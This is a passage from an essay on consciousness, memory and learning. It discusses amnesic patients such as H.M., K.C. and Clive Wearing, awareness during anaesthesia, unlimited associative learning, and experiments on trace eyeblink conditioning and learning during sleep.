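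H.M. was awake and could see and talk about what was around him. In 1968 Brenda Milner and colleagues wrote that he often described his condition as "like waking from a dream". They thought he was like someone just becoming aware of his surroundings who doesn't fully understand them because he can't remember what came before. He had to think about his own state of mind to describe it, so he had reflective self-consciousness. His emotional life is harder to interpret, because any change in it could have come from losing the amygdala rather than from the amnesia.

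De Brigard disputes the claim, often made in textbooks, that H.M. could still learn new skills normally. He points out that H.M. failed at many skill-learning tasks and seldom did as well as healthy people on the others. Suzanne Corkin, who studied H.M. for decades, suggested that remembering earlier attempts helps people improve. If so, Tulving's kinds of memory depend on one another more than his neat pairing implies.

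Tulving based the pairing partly on K.C., another patient. A motorcycle accident in 1981 had destroyed nearly all of K.C.'s hippocampus on both sides and damaged many other parts of his brain. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him at 60. He still knew the facts about himself and the world that he had learned before the accident, but he could not relive a single event from his life or imagine a future one. His intellect, language and working memory were intact. He had lost his sense of smell and part of his visual field, but he still passed tests of visual perception.

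K.C. had been an outgoing thrill-seeker before the accident, but afterwards he was polite, friendly, and rather placid and reserved. He evidently still knew himself, because *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* reports that he could still update his view of his own personality. He could also reason about the long-term consequences of a decision, even though he could not imagine living through them. The amnesia might have caused his change in temperament, but he had so much other damage that it is impossible to tell.

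### Remembering without reliving

Tulving thought that K.C. had lost autonoetic consciousness and that nobody can have episodic memory without it. De Brigard doubts both that autonoetic consciousness is well defined and that episodic memory requires it.

To measure it, Tulving had volunteers study a long list of word pairs such as "musical instrument" and "violin". They then tried to recall the second words, first without help, then with the category as a clue, and finally with the category and the word's first letter. For each word they recalled, they said whether they "remembered" seeing it in the list or simply "knew" that it had been there. People more often said "remember" when they had no clues and "know" when they had the most. Tulving interpreted these answers as distinguishing autonoetic from noetic consciousness.

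Whether people answer "remember" or "know" may show only how strong a memory is. John Wixted found that a single scale of memory strength explains the data better than two kinds of memory do. In 2020 Sharda Umanath and Jennifer Coane reported that most people don't reserve "remember" for events and "know" for facts. Only memory experts came close to using the words as Tulving did, and they had presumably learned this usage from his theory.

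De Brigard also describes people who seem to have episodic memories without the usual feeling of reliving them. One man, M.L., recovered from a severe head injury but felt distant from the events he recalled. Another, R.B., reportedly remembered incidents from his life without feeling that they belonged to him. Klein (2013), in *Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations*, argues that recollection requires several separate systems, including one for ownership and one for the sense of time, so injury could damage one and spare the rest. People with aphantasia, who can't form mental images, have less vivid memories than others but do about as well on many memory tests.

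Tulving could reply that these people, like K.C., know facts about their past but do not really remember it. De Brigard says this reply would defeat the purpose of distinguishing episodic from semantic memory. Tulving introduced episodic memory to explain how people remember single events. If semantic memory can explain that too, we no longer need two kinds of memory.

De Brigard's argument is good, but it needs stronger cases. M.L.'s memories felt distant, which doesn't mean they felt like nothing. De Brigard admits that there is no proper clinical report on R.B. Someone with aphantasia may remember a wedding dimly and still be fully aware of having been there. The evidence against Tulving's measure of autonoetic consciousness is better than the evidence that people can remember events without such consciousness.

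Andonovski, in *Autonoesis and the Galilean science of memory*, explains why autonoesis, the special experience of remembering, became so important to Tulving. Only a theory with a separate episodic memory system predicted this experience, so reports of it seemed to confirm the theory. Newer theories propose a wider system for both memory and imagination. In 2007 Demis Hassabis and colleagues found that five patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus were very poor at imagining new experiences. This was true whether the experience was set in the future or at no particular time, so their difficulty went beyond travelling mentally through their own lives.

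De Brigard suggests that a memory has many components, such as where things were, how they looked and how one felt, and that only the stronger ones become conscious. When enough components become conscious, the memory feels like reliving. On this view, K.C. lost a large class of things to be conscious of, much as someone who goes colour-blind does, rather than a kind of consciousness.

### People who feel they have just woken up

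Clive Wearing, a British musician, developed one of the most severe cases of amnesia on record after a herpes infection of the brain. In his diary, he repeatedly wrote that he had just become conscious. Servais, Gérard and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients*, quote entries such as "I am now awake, I do live". In others, he wrote that his illness had been like death until then, or that his eyesight was working completely again.

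Wearing was awake and could see the page. He could feel the difference between his present state and one he compared to death, and that difference evidently mattered to him. He also knew who "I" was and that he had been ill. But he was wrong that he had only just become conscious, because he had often written the same thing a few minutes earlier and must have been conscious to do so. Like the distracted driver, he concluded that he had not had an experience because he could not remember it.

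In August 2026 Servais and colleagues described three more people who reported this, all patients at Toulouse University Hospital. In each of them, an immune attack on the brain had inflamed the hippocampus and the area around it on both sides.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age and sex** | Man, 50 | Man, 45 | Woman, 54 |
| **Background** | No earlier neurological illness | Lung cancer, with a drug treatment that may have helped set off the attack | An earlier stroke and an earlier spell of amnesia caused by epilepsy |
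| **Memory** | Could not give his address or his sons' ages | Forgot things within seconds or minutes | Forgot events as they happened, and had lost much of her past |
| **What the patient said** | "It feels like I just woke up" | "as if I was here without being here" | "I feel like I'm re-existing today" |
| **Reaction** | Found it strange | Found it strange | Did not question it |

The doctors interviewed the patients on video, scanned their brains and tested their memory. When the patients tried to redraw a complicated figure from memory, all three scored about 4.5 standard deviations below average. They could still speak, understand and recognise objects. Their amnesia was still severe when the doctors tested them again six to nine months later.

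None of the patients had been asleep, but the feeling of waking came suddenly during the interviews and lasted only briefly. Patient 1 said he now realised he was in the room but had not been aware of being there before. Patient 2 compared it to waking from a three-minute nap. Patient 3 said she felt as if she had not seen or heard from herself for a very long time.

Servais and colleagues call this *stream of consciousness impairment*, after William James's description of consciousness as a stream without breaks. They distinguish being aware of something at a given moment from experiencing one moment as continuing the last. Their patients were aware of the room, the doctor and their own confusion. The researchers think the link between each moment and the one before had failed, so that the present kept feeling like a new beginning.

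This link must still have worked over short periods, because nobody could finish a sentence about waking up without keeping the start of the sentence in mind. Over longer periods, the patients' experience may really have broken into pieces, or it may have continued normally and only seemed to have just begun whenever they tried to look back and found nothing. We can't tell from the interviews which is right, since a patient would say the same thing in either case.

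Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because most people with severe amnesia don't report these awakenings. Servais and colleagues cite Alzheimer's disease and Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of amnesia associated with a lack of vitamin B1, as examples. It is uncertain whether H.M.'s "waking from a dream" was the same experience, since his doctors took it for a stock phrase. Perhaps the awakenings occur only when the damage is sudden, so that the brain has no time to adapt, or when it extends beyond the hippocampus to parts of the thalamus that also support memory.

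Another possibility is that some of the awakenings were real. A seizure can interrupt consciousness for a few seconds, and Patient 3's illness had given her epilepsy. This explanation is less likely for the two men, whose EEGs showed no signs of epilepsy. Servais and colleagues present their report as a source of hypotheses, which is reasonable because it covers three patients and nobody knew how to trigger their awakenings. Their definition of the condition requires severe amnesia, so doctors who follow it would never diagnose the condition in someone with a good memory.

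### Experience as a memory of the last half-second

Servais and colleagues connect their cases with the theory in *Consciousness as a Memory System* (Budson, Richman and Kensinger, 2022) that consciousness first evolved as part of episodic memory. In this theory, it bound the sights, sounds and other elements of an event into a record that the brain could store, replay and rearrange to imagine the future. People later came to use consciousness for solving problems, abstract thought and language.

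The theory is also about what happens whenever anyone has an experience:

1. The brain perceives things, makes decisions and starts actions unconsciously.
2. Perhaps half a second later, the person consciously remembers what the brain has perceived, decided or done.
3. The brain marks the memory with the time of the original event, so the person doesn't notice the delay.
4. So people never experience the world directly. They experience memories of it.

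Budson and colleagues give the example of a walker who crosses the street after hearing the bark of a dog that chased them last week. Simple conditioning could have made the walker cross, so consciousness may have played no part in causing the action. But they say consciousness was needed to form a memory of the chase and to recall it.

Budson and colleagues' main evidence comes from cases in which a later event changes the experience of an earlier one. If a red disc appears for 40 milliseconds and a green disc replaces it for another 40, people see a single yellow disc. In another experiment, a blue dot appears at the top of a screen and then a red dot at the bottom. People see one dot move down and change colour halfway, although the brain has no information about the red dot until it appears. Budson and colleagues say this is easy to understand if people are remembering the dots, because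 memory often fills in what must have happened.

Budson and colleagues also cite experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, who stimulated the touch area of the cortex in awake patients. The patients felt a tingle only if the stimulation lasted about half a second. Budson and colleagues suggest that all conscious perception may be delayed by about that long.

These findings are good evidence that the brain takes time to determine what a person experiences, but they don't show that the experience is a memory. Sunlight takes eight minutes to reach us, yet watching a sunset isn't remembering one. The brain might wait for both dots before producing any experience of movement, and in that case the person would have no earlier experience to remember.

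The theory conflicts with Block's view that a person can experience the noise of a pneumatic drill before noticing it. Budson and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone notices a clock striking and can count the strokes they had missed. They hold that the earlier strokes were unconscious and became conscious only when the listener remembered them. They say the same about the letters in Sperling's arrays, and see no need to distinguish phenomenal from access consciousness.

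Experiments on unconscious memory challenge the theory of Budson and colleagues. In 2017 Darinka Trübutschek and colleagues briefly showed people a target and asked them, after a delay, where it had been. People guessed better than chance even when they said they had not seen it. Budson and colleagues accept the result but say that "working memory" may not be the best name for what the brain was doing. Elsewhere they remark that an unconscious form of explicit memory would be an unconscious conscious memory, which is a contradiction. This protects their theory by definition, because if memory counts as explicit only when it is conscious, no experiment could find explicit memory without consciousness.

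Madan objects to this in a commentary on the theory. He agrees that people usually remember events consciously, but thinks they can also use episodic memory without being conscious of it. He would count an animal as having episodic memory if it can recall what happened, where and when, whether or not it relives the event. He also argues that consciousness can exist without episodic memory, as it did in H.M. and Wearing.

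Budson and colleagues concede that damage to the hippocampus does not seem to disrupt consciousness in the ordinary sense, and that people with such damage still consciously experience perceptions, decisions and actions. But they stress that these patients lose other abilities, such as noticing subtle differences between scenes, imagining the future and updating their sense of who they are. They also speculate that a person born without any working hippocampus would not have normal consciousness. However, people with partial damage from around birth learn facts normally and have no obvious impairment of consciousness.

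The theory survives this concession because Budson and colleagues count sensory, working, episodic and semantic memory as a single system, to which every part of the cortex contributes. A patient without a hippocampus has lost only part of that system. But the theory was striking mostly for its claim about episodic memory, and amnesic patients can be conscious without episodic memory. Even if consciousness evolved to serve episodic memory, it needn't disappear when that memory is lost.

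### Sadness that outlasts its cause

Amnesia also separates an emotion from the memory of what caused it. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) studied a small group of patients with severe amnesia from damage limited to the hippocampus on both sides. The patients watched sad film clips on one day and funny ones on another. The sad clips included a funeral, and the funny ones showed practical jokes, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*.

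Five to ten minutes after the clips ended, the patients remembered few or none of the details. They rated their feelings before the clips, straight afterwards, and again 20 to 30 minutes later. At the last rating, they still felt sadder than they had before the sad clips and happier than they had before the funny ones.

So people can go on feeling sad without remembering why. LeDoux and Brown think the cortex produces emotions by combining several kinds of information, including memories, but they can accept this result because the patients could still think about themselves in the present and still knew what sadness was. The result is a greater problem for the view that amnesic patients' experience starts afresh every few minutes, because their mood carried over. Perhaps only a change in the body or brain lasted, and the patients felt sad anew each time they were asked. Even then, their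 mood would have connected one part of the afternoon with the next, whether or not they noticed.

### Squeezing a hand under anaesthetic

Surgical patients provide a way to test whether people can be conscious of something and keep no memory of it. The usual method is to ask them after an operation whether they remember anything, but *General Anesthesia* points out that this misses any experience they have forgotten. Asking them during the operation is also difficult, because anaesthetists often give a drug that paralyses the muscles.

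The *isolated forearm technique* gets round this. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm, which keeps the drug out of the forearm. Once the patient seems unconscious, someone asks them to squeeze a hand. Anaesthetists take a squeeze as a sign of *connected consciousness*, meaning the patient is aware of their surroundings, not unconscious or dreaming.

Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, combined 22 studies. Of 1,131 patients, 393 (35%) responded at some point between the start of the anaesthetic and the end of surgery. Researchers later asked 485 of the patients what they remembered, and only 30 (6%) recalled anything of the surgery. The studies were mostly of low quality, and only seven were randomised controlled trials. Linassi and colleagues also judged 16 of the 34 drug combinations inadequate.

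The rate in ordinary practice is probably much lower. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports on 260 patients at six hospitals, whom researchers tested just after an anaesthetist had put a breathing tube into the windpipe. Twelve (4.6%) responded, and five of those squeezed a second time to signal pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything. Linassi's total includes these 260 patients. Among the other 871, the rate was 44%, so the figure evidently depends heavily on the drugs and on when researchers test for a response.

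Responding patients rarely move on their own to alert the staff, though a person fully aware of an operation would surely try to attract attention. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* therefore advises caution in interpreting the squeezes. These patients may be only dimly conscious, or may have no will to act, like the woman with akinetic mutism who followed conversations but had nothing to say. Still, it is hard to explain answering a question about pain as a reflex.

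If these patients were conscious, then people can have an experience, even a painful one, and form no lasting memory of it. Adults can't remember being babies either, and few people conclude from this that babies have no experiences. But the patients had to keep the instruction in mind long enough to obey it, so their squeezes don't show that experience can occur without *any* memory.

### Continuity, an extended self and experience itself

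K.C. could neither form new memories of events nor relive old ones, yet he still saw, reasoned and held conversations. We would expect this if episodic memory modulates consciousness but is not a constituent of it. Episodic memory lets people re-experience past events and, if Servais and colleagues are right, helps the present feel like a continuation of the past.

Episodic memory also contributes to the sense of being the same person over time. Dafni-Merom and Arzy (2023), in *Consciousness, Memory, and the Human Self*, propose studying the link between memory and consciousness through this extended self. Amnesia damages this sense of self less than one might expect. *Sameness and the self* describes D.B., a 79-year-old man whose heart had stopped, leaving his brain short of oxygen. Afterward, he could not recollect anything he had ever done, but he still knew what sort of person he was.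 When researchers asked him twice to rate his personality, his answers were consistent and matched his daughter's description of him.

Semantic memory plays a different role. LeDoux points out that people need memory to recognise what they see, since nobody is born knowing about pencils or tuna sandwiches. Budson and colleagues describe patients with dementia who no longer know what a rabbit or a pumpkin is, and regard this as losing one form of consciousness. Such a patient, looking at a pumpkin, presumably still sees something round and orange. The experience has less meaning without the concept, but there is no reason to think it has stopped.

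Memory of the last second or so has the best claim to be part of experience itself. The philosopher Edmund Husserl thought that every experience includes a sense of what has just happened and what is about to happen. To hear the horn as one long blast, the driver must still be aware of its beginning while she hears its end. The physician Alan McComas identifies consciousness with a sequence of short-term memories and holds that the hippocampus is responsible for it. But K.C. was conscious with almost no hippocampus, so other parts of the brain must be able to hold on to the immediate past.

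This brief retention can't be enough for consciousness, since Trübutschek's volunteers retained the position of targets they had not seen. It is harder to test whether consciousness requires it. H.M., K.C. and the patients in Toulouse could all follow a conversation, so none of them had lost this ability. Someone who had lost it completely might still have flashes of colour or pain, but could not remember a question long enough to tell anyone about them.

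## Experiments on learning with and without awareness

People with severe amnesia can still learn some things. If a tone repeatedly comes just before a puff of air to the eye, they start to blink at the tone, and they learn this as fast as anyone else. So learning doesn't always depend on conscious memory. Some researchers nevertheless connect consciousness closely with learning, and they make three different claims:

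- A brain becomes conscious by learning.
- An animal that can learn in certain ways must be conscious.
- People can learn certain things only if they are aware of them.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a newborn might be conscious before it has learned anything, and adults might still have to notice some patterns to learn them.

### Learning to be conscious

The psychologist Axel Cleeremans defined consciousness in 2007 as "the brain's theory about itself". *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review, describes his *radical plasticity thesis*, which says that brains acquire this theory through experience. Cleeremans gave a fuller version in 2011, which runs roughly as follows:

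1. Networks in the brain learn to respond to the world. Their activity is unconscious.
2. Other networks learn to predict what the first networks will do, and so come to describe the brain's activity to itself.
3. The brain also learns to care about some of its states more than others.
4. Conscious experience is based on these learned descriptions, together with their emotional value.

*The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* illustrates a later version of the theory with a frightened child who complains of a stomach ache and is allowed to stay home from school. The fear goes away, so the child complains again the next time, perhaps without knowing why. The habit can stay unconscious for as long as it works. If a parent becomes irritated, the habit has a bad consequence that the brain didn't predict, which gives the brain a reason to represent what it has been doing.

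Psychologists study a similar change in the laboratory by asking volunteers to press keys in response to lights that follow a repeating sequence. The volunteers get faster even if they don't notice the sequence, and some later become aware of it. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning* compares two explanations. Cleeremans would say that the brain has learned about its own knowledge, a theory related to Rosenthal's. According to the rival account, something unexpected happens, such as a volunteer pressing a key surprisingly early, and the volunteer looks for the reason and finds the sequence. On that account, learning provides something to be conscious of without itself producing consciousness.

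Newborn babies are a problem for Cleeremans's theory. They have had little time to learn about their own brain activity, so the theory seems to imply that they feel little or nothing when a nurse pricks their heel for a blood test. He could reply that learning starts in the womb, since newborns prefer their mother's voice to a stranger's. But recognising a voice is much simpler than describing one's own mental states. Alternatively, genes might build some of the descriptions into the brain before birth. Newborns could then feel pain, but learning would be only one way of becoming conscious.

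Even if Cleeremans is right about how people become conscious, some experiences may not involve learning. Someone who learned to swim as a child can swim a length without learning anything new. Cleeremans thinks the brain is always learning about itself, but his theory gives no obvious reason why experience would stop if the brain's descriptions of itself stayed the same for a minute.

### Unlimited associative learning

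The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka looked for a sign of consciousness in animals that can't report their experiences. They chose an advanced form of associative learning, or learning that one thing goes with another. They call it *unlimited associative learning* because an animal that has it could never live long enough to form all the associations it is capable of. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) list five components of it in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*. The examples in the table are of a dog that dislikes the vet.

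| Component | What the dog can learn |
|---|---|
| **Compound stimuli** | The vet comes in a white van with a blue stripe and a rattling engine. Other white vans and other rattles are harmless. |
| **Novel stimuli** | It can learn this about a van unlike any it has met before, which sets off no reflex. |
| **Second-order conditioning** | The gate squeaks before the van appears, so the dog comes to fear the squeak too. |
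| **Trace conditioning** | It can connect the van with the vet even if the van is out of sight for a few seconds before the vet walks in. |
| **Flexible values** | If the van starts to bring a friendly dog-walker instead, the dog soon stops fearing it. |

Ginsburg and Jablonka borrowed their method from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree on what life is but largely agree on a list of features that are together enough for it, including a boundary, a metabolism and reproduction. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single ability that requires all of these features, and proposed the ability to pass on an unlimited range of variations, as DNA does. Anything that evolved this ability must be alive, or depend on something alive, as a virus does.

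The argument about consciousness has the same form:

1. Eight capacities are together enough to make a living thing conscious. It makes information widely available within its brain, perceives whole objects, attends selectively, represents the world and its own body, integrates information over time, evaluates things as good or bad, acts, and distinguishes itself from everything else.
2. No animal could have evolved unlimited associative learning without all eight.
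3. So an animal with unlimited associative learning is conscious.

Learning is only a marker of consciousness in this argument, just as running up six flights of stairs is a sign of a working heart, which also works at rest. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness: its goals, its functions and the emergence of a new category of selection*, say that the processes underlying the eight capacities *constitute* minimal experience. A woman who stares at the ceiling and learns nothing can therefore be fully conscious.

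One of those processes is evaluation, so the 2025 paper seems to treat something close to affect as part of consciousness. The argument above doesn't support that. Birch and colleagues stress that the eight capacities together are enough for consciousness, but that they don't claim any one of them is necessary, so a creature with only six might still have experience.

For the same reason, an animal that fails the test may still be conscious. People with damage to the hippocampus, for example, have trouble with trace conditioning, one of the five components, yet they can say what they see and feel.

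Rosenthal would reject the first premise, because nothing on the list requires an animal to represent its own mental states. Birch and colleagues reply that higher-order theorists have no convincing evidence that such representation is needed. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* raises a different doubt, which is that the hippocampus and the cortex next to it could do much of their work unconsciously, even though they may be the clearest example of a system that evolved for flexible learning.

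We can also easily imagine a fairly simple computer program that learns in all five ways and has few of the eight capacities. Birch and colleagues compare such a program to a virus and argue that, because conscious beings would have designed it, it wouldn't show that this kind of learning could have *evolved* without consciousness. That is a fair answer, and it means that they wouldn't call a machine conscious merely because it passed the test. But the program would still show that a simple mechanism can learn in this way. Such a mechanism might also have evolved, in a bee for instance, and the second premise would then be false.

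*In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch, 2019), a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, called the link between learning and consciousness promising but untested. A surprising amount of learning happens without awareness. In one experiment, volunteers received electric shocks after pictures shown too briefly for them to see, and their skin began to react to the pictures. Rats can even learn to avoid shocks to their legs after experimenters have cut the spinal cord above the legs, so that no information about the shocks reaches the brain.

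None of these cases includes all five components. Birch knew of no one who had shown any second-order conditioning with pictures or sounds that people didn't consciously perceive, but also of no one who had looked for it and failed to find it. Nobody had tested honeybees for all five components together either, although bees have shown several of them separately.

### A signal and a puff of air

Trace conditioning is the component psychologists have studied most closely in connection with awareness. They compare it with *delay conditioning*, in which the signal is still present when the puff of air arrives. The table gives the timing used in *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, an experiment by Gabrielle Weidemann and colleagues.

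| Time from the start of the signal | Delay conditioning | Trace conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Signal starts | Signal starts |
| 250 ms | Signal continues | Signal stops |
| 250–1,250 ms | Signal continues | Nothing |
| 1,250 ms | Puff starts | Puff starts |
| 1,350 ms | Signal and puff stop together | Puff stops |

The next trial begins 10 to 15 seconds later. Weidemann and colleagues counted a blink as learned if it came in the half-second before the puff.

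Trace conditioning differs from delay conditioning only in leaving a one-second gap between the signal and the puff of air, but it seems to require more of the brain. Delay conditioning depends mainly on the cerebellum, which does not seem to support consciousness. In trace conditioning, the brain also has to connect the puff with a signal that has already ended, which requires the hippocampus.

*Classical conditioning and brain systems* (Clark and Squire, 1998) reports an experiment on four patients with amnesia and a group of healthy volunteers. Everyone heard two sounds, only one of which predicted a puff of air to the eye. Learning meant blinking more at that sound than at the other. The patients learned normally in the delay procedure but not at all in the trace procedure. Healthy volunteers who had worked out which sound predicted the puff did no better in the delay procedure than those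 who hadn't, but only they learned in the trace procedure.

Clark and Squire concluded that trace conditioning "requires the acquisition and retention of conscious knowledge" (quoted in *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation*). They suggested that it could therefore be used to study awareness in animals.

Their next experiment, *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), controlled who became aware. A demanding second task kept some volunteers from noticing the pattern, and this disrupted trace conditioning but not delay conditioning. Explaining the pattern beforehand made trace conditioning easier. But trace conditioning suffered again when volunteers heard the explanation and then did the second task, which ignorance of the pattern can't easily explain. Perhaps the task used up the attention they needed to keep the sound in mind for a second, and awareness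 of the pattern was less important than Clark and Squire thought.

A third experiment, *Trace and Delay Eyeblink Conditioning* (2001), used the gambler's fallacy. After several signals in a row without a puff, people feel that a puff is due, and after several puffs in a row they expect a break. In the trace procedure, people blinked most when they most expected a puff. In the delay procedure, they blinked most after a run of puffs, when they least expected another. This mismatch is the best evidence that delay conditioning can work independently of what people consciously believe.

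### Failures to find learning without awareness

Weidemann's group has repeatedly obtained different results. In *Parallel acquisition of awareness and differential delay eyeblink conditioning*, Weidemann and Antees (2012) had volunteers press a button to show how strongly they expected the puff. Expectation and learned blinks developed at about the same time, even in the delay procedure. When a distracting task slowed awareness, only people who could predict the puff learned to blink at the right signal.

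Weidemann and colleagues explain that earlier experiments with two signals had also given mixed results. Clark's colleague Joe Manns and others responded in 2002 that telling two signals apart may sometimes require conscious memory even in the delay procedure, and that a single signal is a better test of unconscious learning. Clark presents a single-signal experiment in a set of slides, *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*. In the trace procedure, people who were more aware of the pattern blinked more (a correlation of 0.49). In the delay procedure, awareness made no clear difference (−0.13). But each correlation comes from only 20 people, so a result of −0.13 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.3.

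With a single signal, almost everyone notices the pattern within a few trials, so it is hard to find unaware people to study. Weidemann and colleagues (2013) disguised the pattern and tested 166 people. This time, awareness was strongly associated with learning in both procedures. The experiment was much larger than Clark's, so its result for delay conditioning deserves more weight.

A correlation between awareness and learned blinking can't show which came first. People might learn to blink because they expect the puff of air, or they might notice the pattern because they notice themselves blinking. In *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, Weidemann and colleagues (2016) changed awareness directly. They hid the connection between a picture and the puff by mixing two reaction-time tasks. People had to attend to the pictures, but many never noticed the connection, and those people didn't learn to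 blink. When the experimenters told people about the connection, learned blinks increased greatly.

Clark could object that people who know a puff is coming may blink on purpose. *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning* reports that people can voluntarily produce blinks that look like learned ones, so an instruction might add deliberate blinks without affecting what the cerebellum learns. This would explain why instructed people blink more, but not why uninstructed people failed to learn at all after so many trials.

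All these volunteers could consciously perceive the signals and feel the puff, and were unaware only of the connection between them. Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory predicts that people can't learn across a gap if they never consciously perceive the signal, which Clark and Squire's experiments don't test. An animal's failure at trace conditioning also doesn't show that it feels nothing, since the unaware volunteers failed too, though they could feel the puff.

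### Showing that someone doesn't know something

To demonstrate unconscious learning, an experimenter has to show that people learned something and that they were unaware of it. The second is harder to prove. The usual evidence is a low score on a questionnaire, which people often fill in only after the experiment. They may have noticed the pattern and forgotten it, been too unsure to mention it, or noticed something slightly different that the questions didn't cover.

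The psychologists Peter Lovibond and David Shanks have argued that such weaknesses are widespread in the research on delay conditioning. *In the Blink of an Eye* summarises their view that nobody has yet proved that delay conditioning can happen without awareness, because the studies used inadequate tests or procedures that led researchers to underestimate what people knew. *Conditioning, awareness, and the hippocampus* raised similar worries about how Clark and Squire assessed awareness. Clark and Squire's groups of aware and unaware volunteers also had only three to seven people each.

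Small studies tend to make people seem less aware than they are. Suppose ten volunteers each answer 20 true/false questions about a pattern. If they know the answer to one question in ten and guess the rest, they will together get 110 out of 200 right on average. They need at least 115 to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level. About three times in four they will fall short, and the experimenter will find "no evidence of awareness" in people who were partly aware.

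In 2016 Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and Shanks found this happening on a large scale when they reviewed 73 studies of *contextual cuing*, in which people get faster at finding a target on a screen when the surrounding shapes appear in an arrangement they have seen before. Many of the studies had reported that people couldn't recognise the repeated arrangements, but the combined results showed that people recognised them somewhat better than chance.

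This undermines many claims of unconscious learning, but it doesn't prove that the learning was conscious. A group can score above chance even if only a few members noticed the pattern. People may also guess correctly without feeling that they know anything, as patients with blindsight do. The spinal rats and the gambler's-fallacy experiment are less vulnerable to this criticism, because neither relies on a questionnaire to show a lack of awareness.

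### Patients who learn without responding

Trace conditioning does not require people to speak or follow instructions, so researchers can test it in patients who do neither. In 2009, Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues tested it in patients in unresponsive wakefulness or a minimally conscious state. They played two tones, one of which was followed, after a gap, by a puff of air to the eye. Electrodes near the eye recorded activity in the muscles that close it.

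Some patients began to tense these muscles after the first tone, and tensed them more strongly as the puff approached. Healthy volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol showed no such learning. The patients who learned best tended to have lost less of their cortex and were more likely to show signs of recovery later.

Bekinschtein and colleagues suggested that the patients might be partly conscious. If trace conditioning requires awareness, some people diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness must be aware of the tones and of what follows them. This fits the finding that some patients imagined playing tennis when asked. But the inference depends on the premise that trace conditioning requires awareness. One could equally assume that the patients are unconscious and conclude that it doesn't. In 2011 Bekinschtein and colleagues acknowledged that even sea slugs can learn across a gap between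 stimuli, though they still considered the procedure one of the best tests for people who can't report.

The link between learning and recovery doesn't show whether patients were aware during the test, because a patient with a less damaged brain is likely to learn more and recover more either way. Doctors could still use the test to help predict who will improve.

### Learning asleep and under anaesthetic

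Sleep is a better way to separate learning from awareness, because experimenters can wake the learners and ask them about it. In 2012 Anat Arzi and colleagues played tones to sleeping volunteers, following some with a pleasant smell and others with an unpleasant one. People sniff more deeply at a pleasant smell even when asleep, and after a while the tones alone had the same effect. The next morning the volunteers still sniffed differently at the two kinds of tone, though they didn't know they had learned anything.

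This was trace conditioning, with a gap between the tone and the smell, so it is a serious problem for the view that trace conditioning always requires conscious knowledge. The sleepers might have been aware of the tones in a dream and forgotten it, but they would also have had to notice which tone went with which smell, which seems unlikely in a dream. It is more likely that the sleeping brain can learn some connections across a gap and that blinking at a puff of air is a special case.

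Sleepers may even learn something about words. In 2019 Marc Züst and colleagues played people in deep sleep pairs consisting of a made-up word and a real one, such as "tofer" and "key". After waking, the participants judged whether each made-up word meant something that would fit in a shoebox. They felt they were guessing but did better than chance, though only for pairs in which the second word had repeatedly coincided with the peak of a slow brain wave.

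General anaesthesia usually suppresses consciousness more thoroughly than sleep. In May 2026, Kalman Katlowitz and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that recorded hundreds of single neurons in the hippocampus of patients anaesthetised for epilepsy surgery. Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* explains that the patients heard a repeating tone with an occasional different one. The neurons responded differently to the unusual tones, and the difference grew over time. The team also found that the hippocampus was processing language.

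A new tone may stand out only because neurons respond less to a repeated one. That wouldn't be learning in any interesting sense, but it doesn't easily explain why the neurons got better at telling the tones apart. It is also uncertain whether every patient was unconscious throughout, since many people can squeeze a hand on request during surgery. Technology Networks' *Unconscious Brains Can Still Process Language* notes that the study covered one type of anaesthesia and one region of the brain.

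The finding also seems to conflict with a proposed test for unconsciousness. *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep* (Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may have lost consciousness when only the auditory cortex still responds to a change of sound. But neurons in the hippocampus, which is outside the auditory cortex, responded to such changes under anaesthetic. Recording from single neurons may pick up activity that larger electrodes miss.

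A finding in rats gives a hint of how such learning might leave a trace. *Effects of Propofol General Anesthesia on Olfactory Relearning* reports that when rats were fully anaesthetised, a new smell could still switch on a learning-associated gene in their olfactory cortex. But a gene or a neuron can respond to an experience that the animal doesn't later remember, and Bekinschtein's volunteers learned nothing under propofol.

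### When learning stops

If learning is a constituent of consciousness, experience should stop whenever all learning stops. No experiment has tested this directly, because nobody has found a person who has stopped learning altogether. Even the most severely amnesic patients learn to blink at a tone, and the brain constantly adjusts its connections. The many cases of learning without awareness show that learning isn't enough for consciousness, but they don't test whether it is a constituent, since a constituent needn't be enough by itself.

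The closest evidence comes from amnesic patients, who have lost much of their ability to learn. They are much worse than other people at learning facts, events, and associations between stimuli separated by a one-second gap, but they don't report seeing or feeling less in the present. If learning were part of every experience, we might expect losing so much of it to affect what they see.

Past learning clearly affects what people are conscious of, as when a wine taster learns to notice new flavours. It can also make people stop being conscious of things. When the driver was seventeen, she had to think about every gear change and every bend. After years of practice, she can drive while thinking about her brother. A modulator can work in both directions like this, so learning fits better in the modulator column of the table. Cleeremans may still be right that nobody becomes conscious without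 having learned something first, but learning would then be an enabling condition in a person's past.

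## Reports of experience without a self

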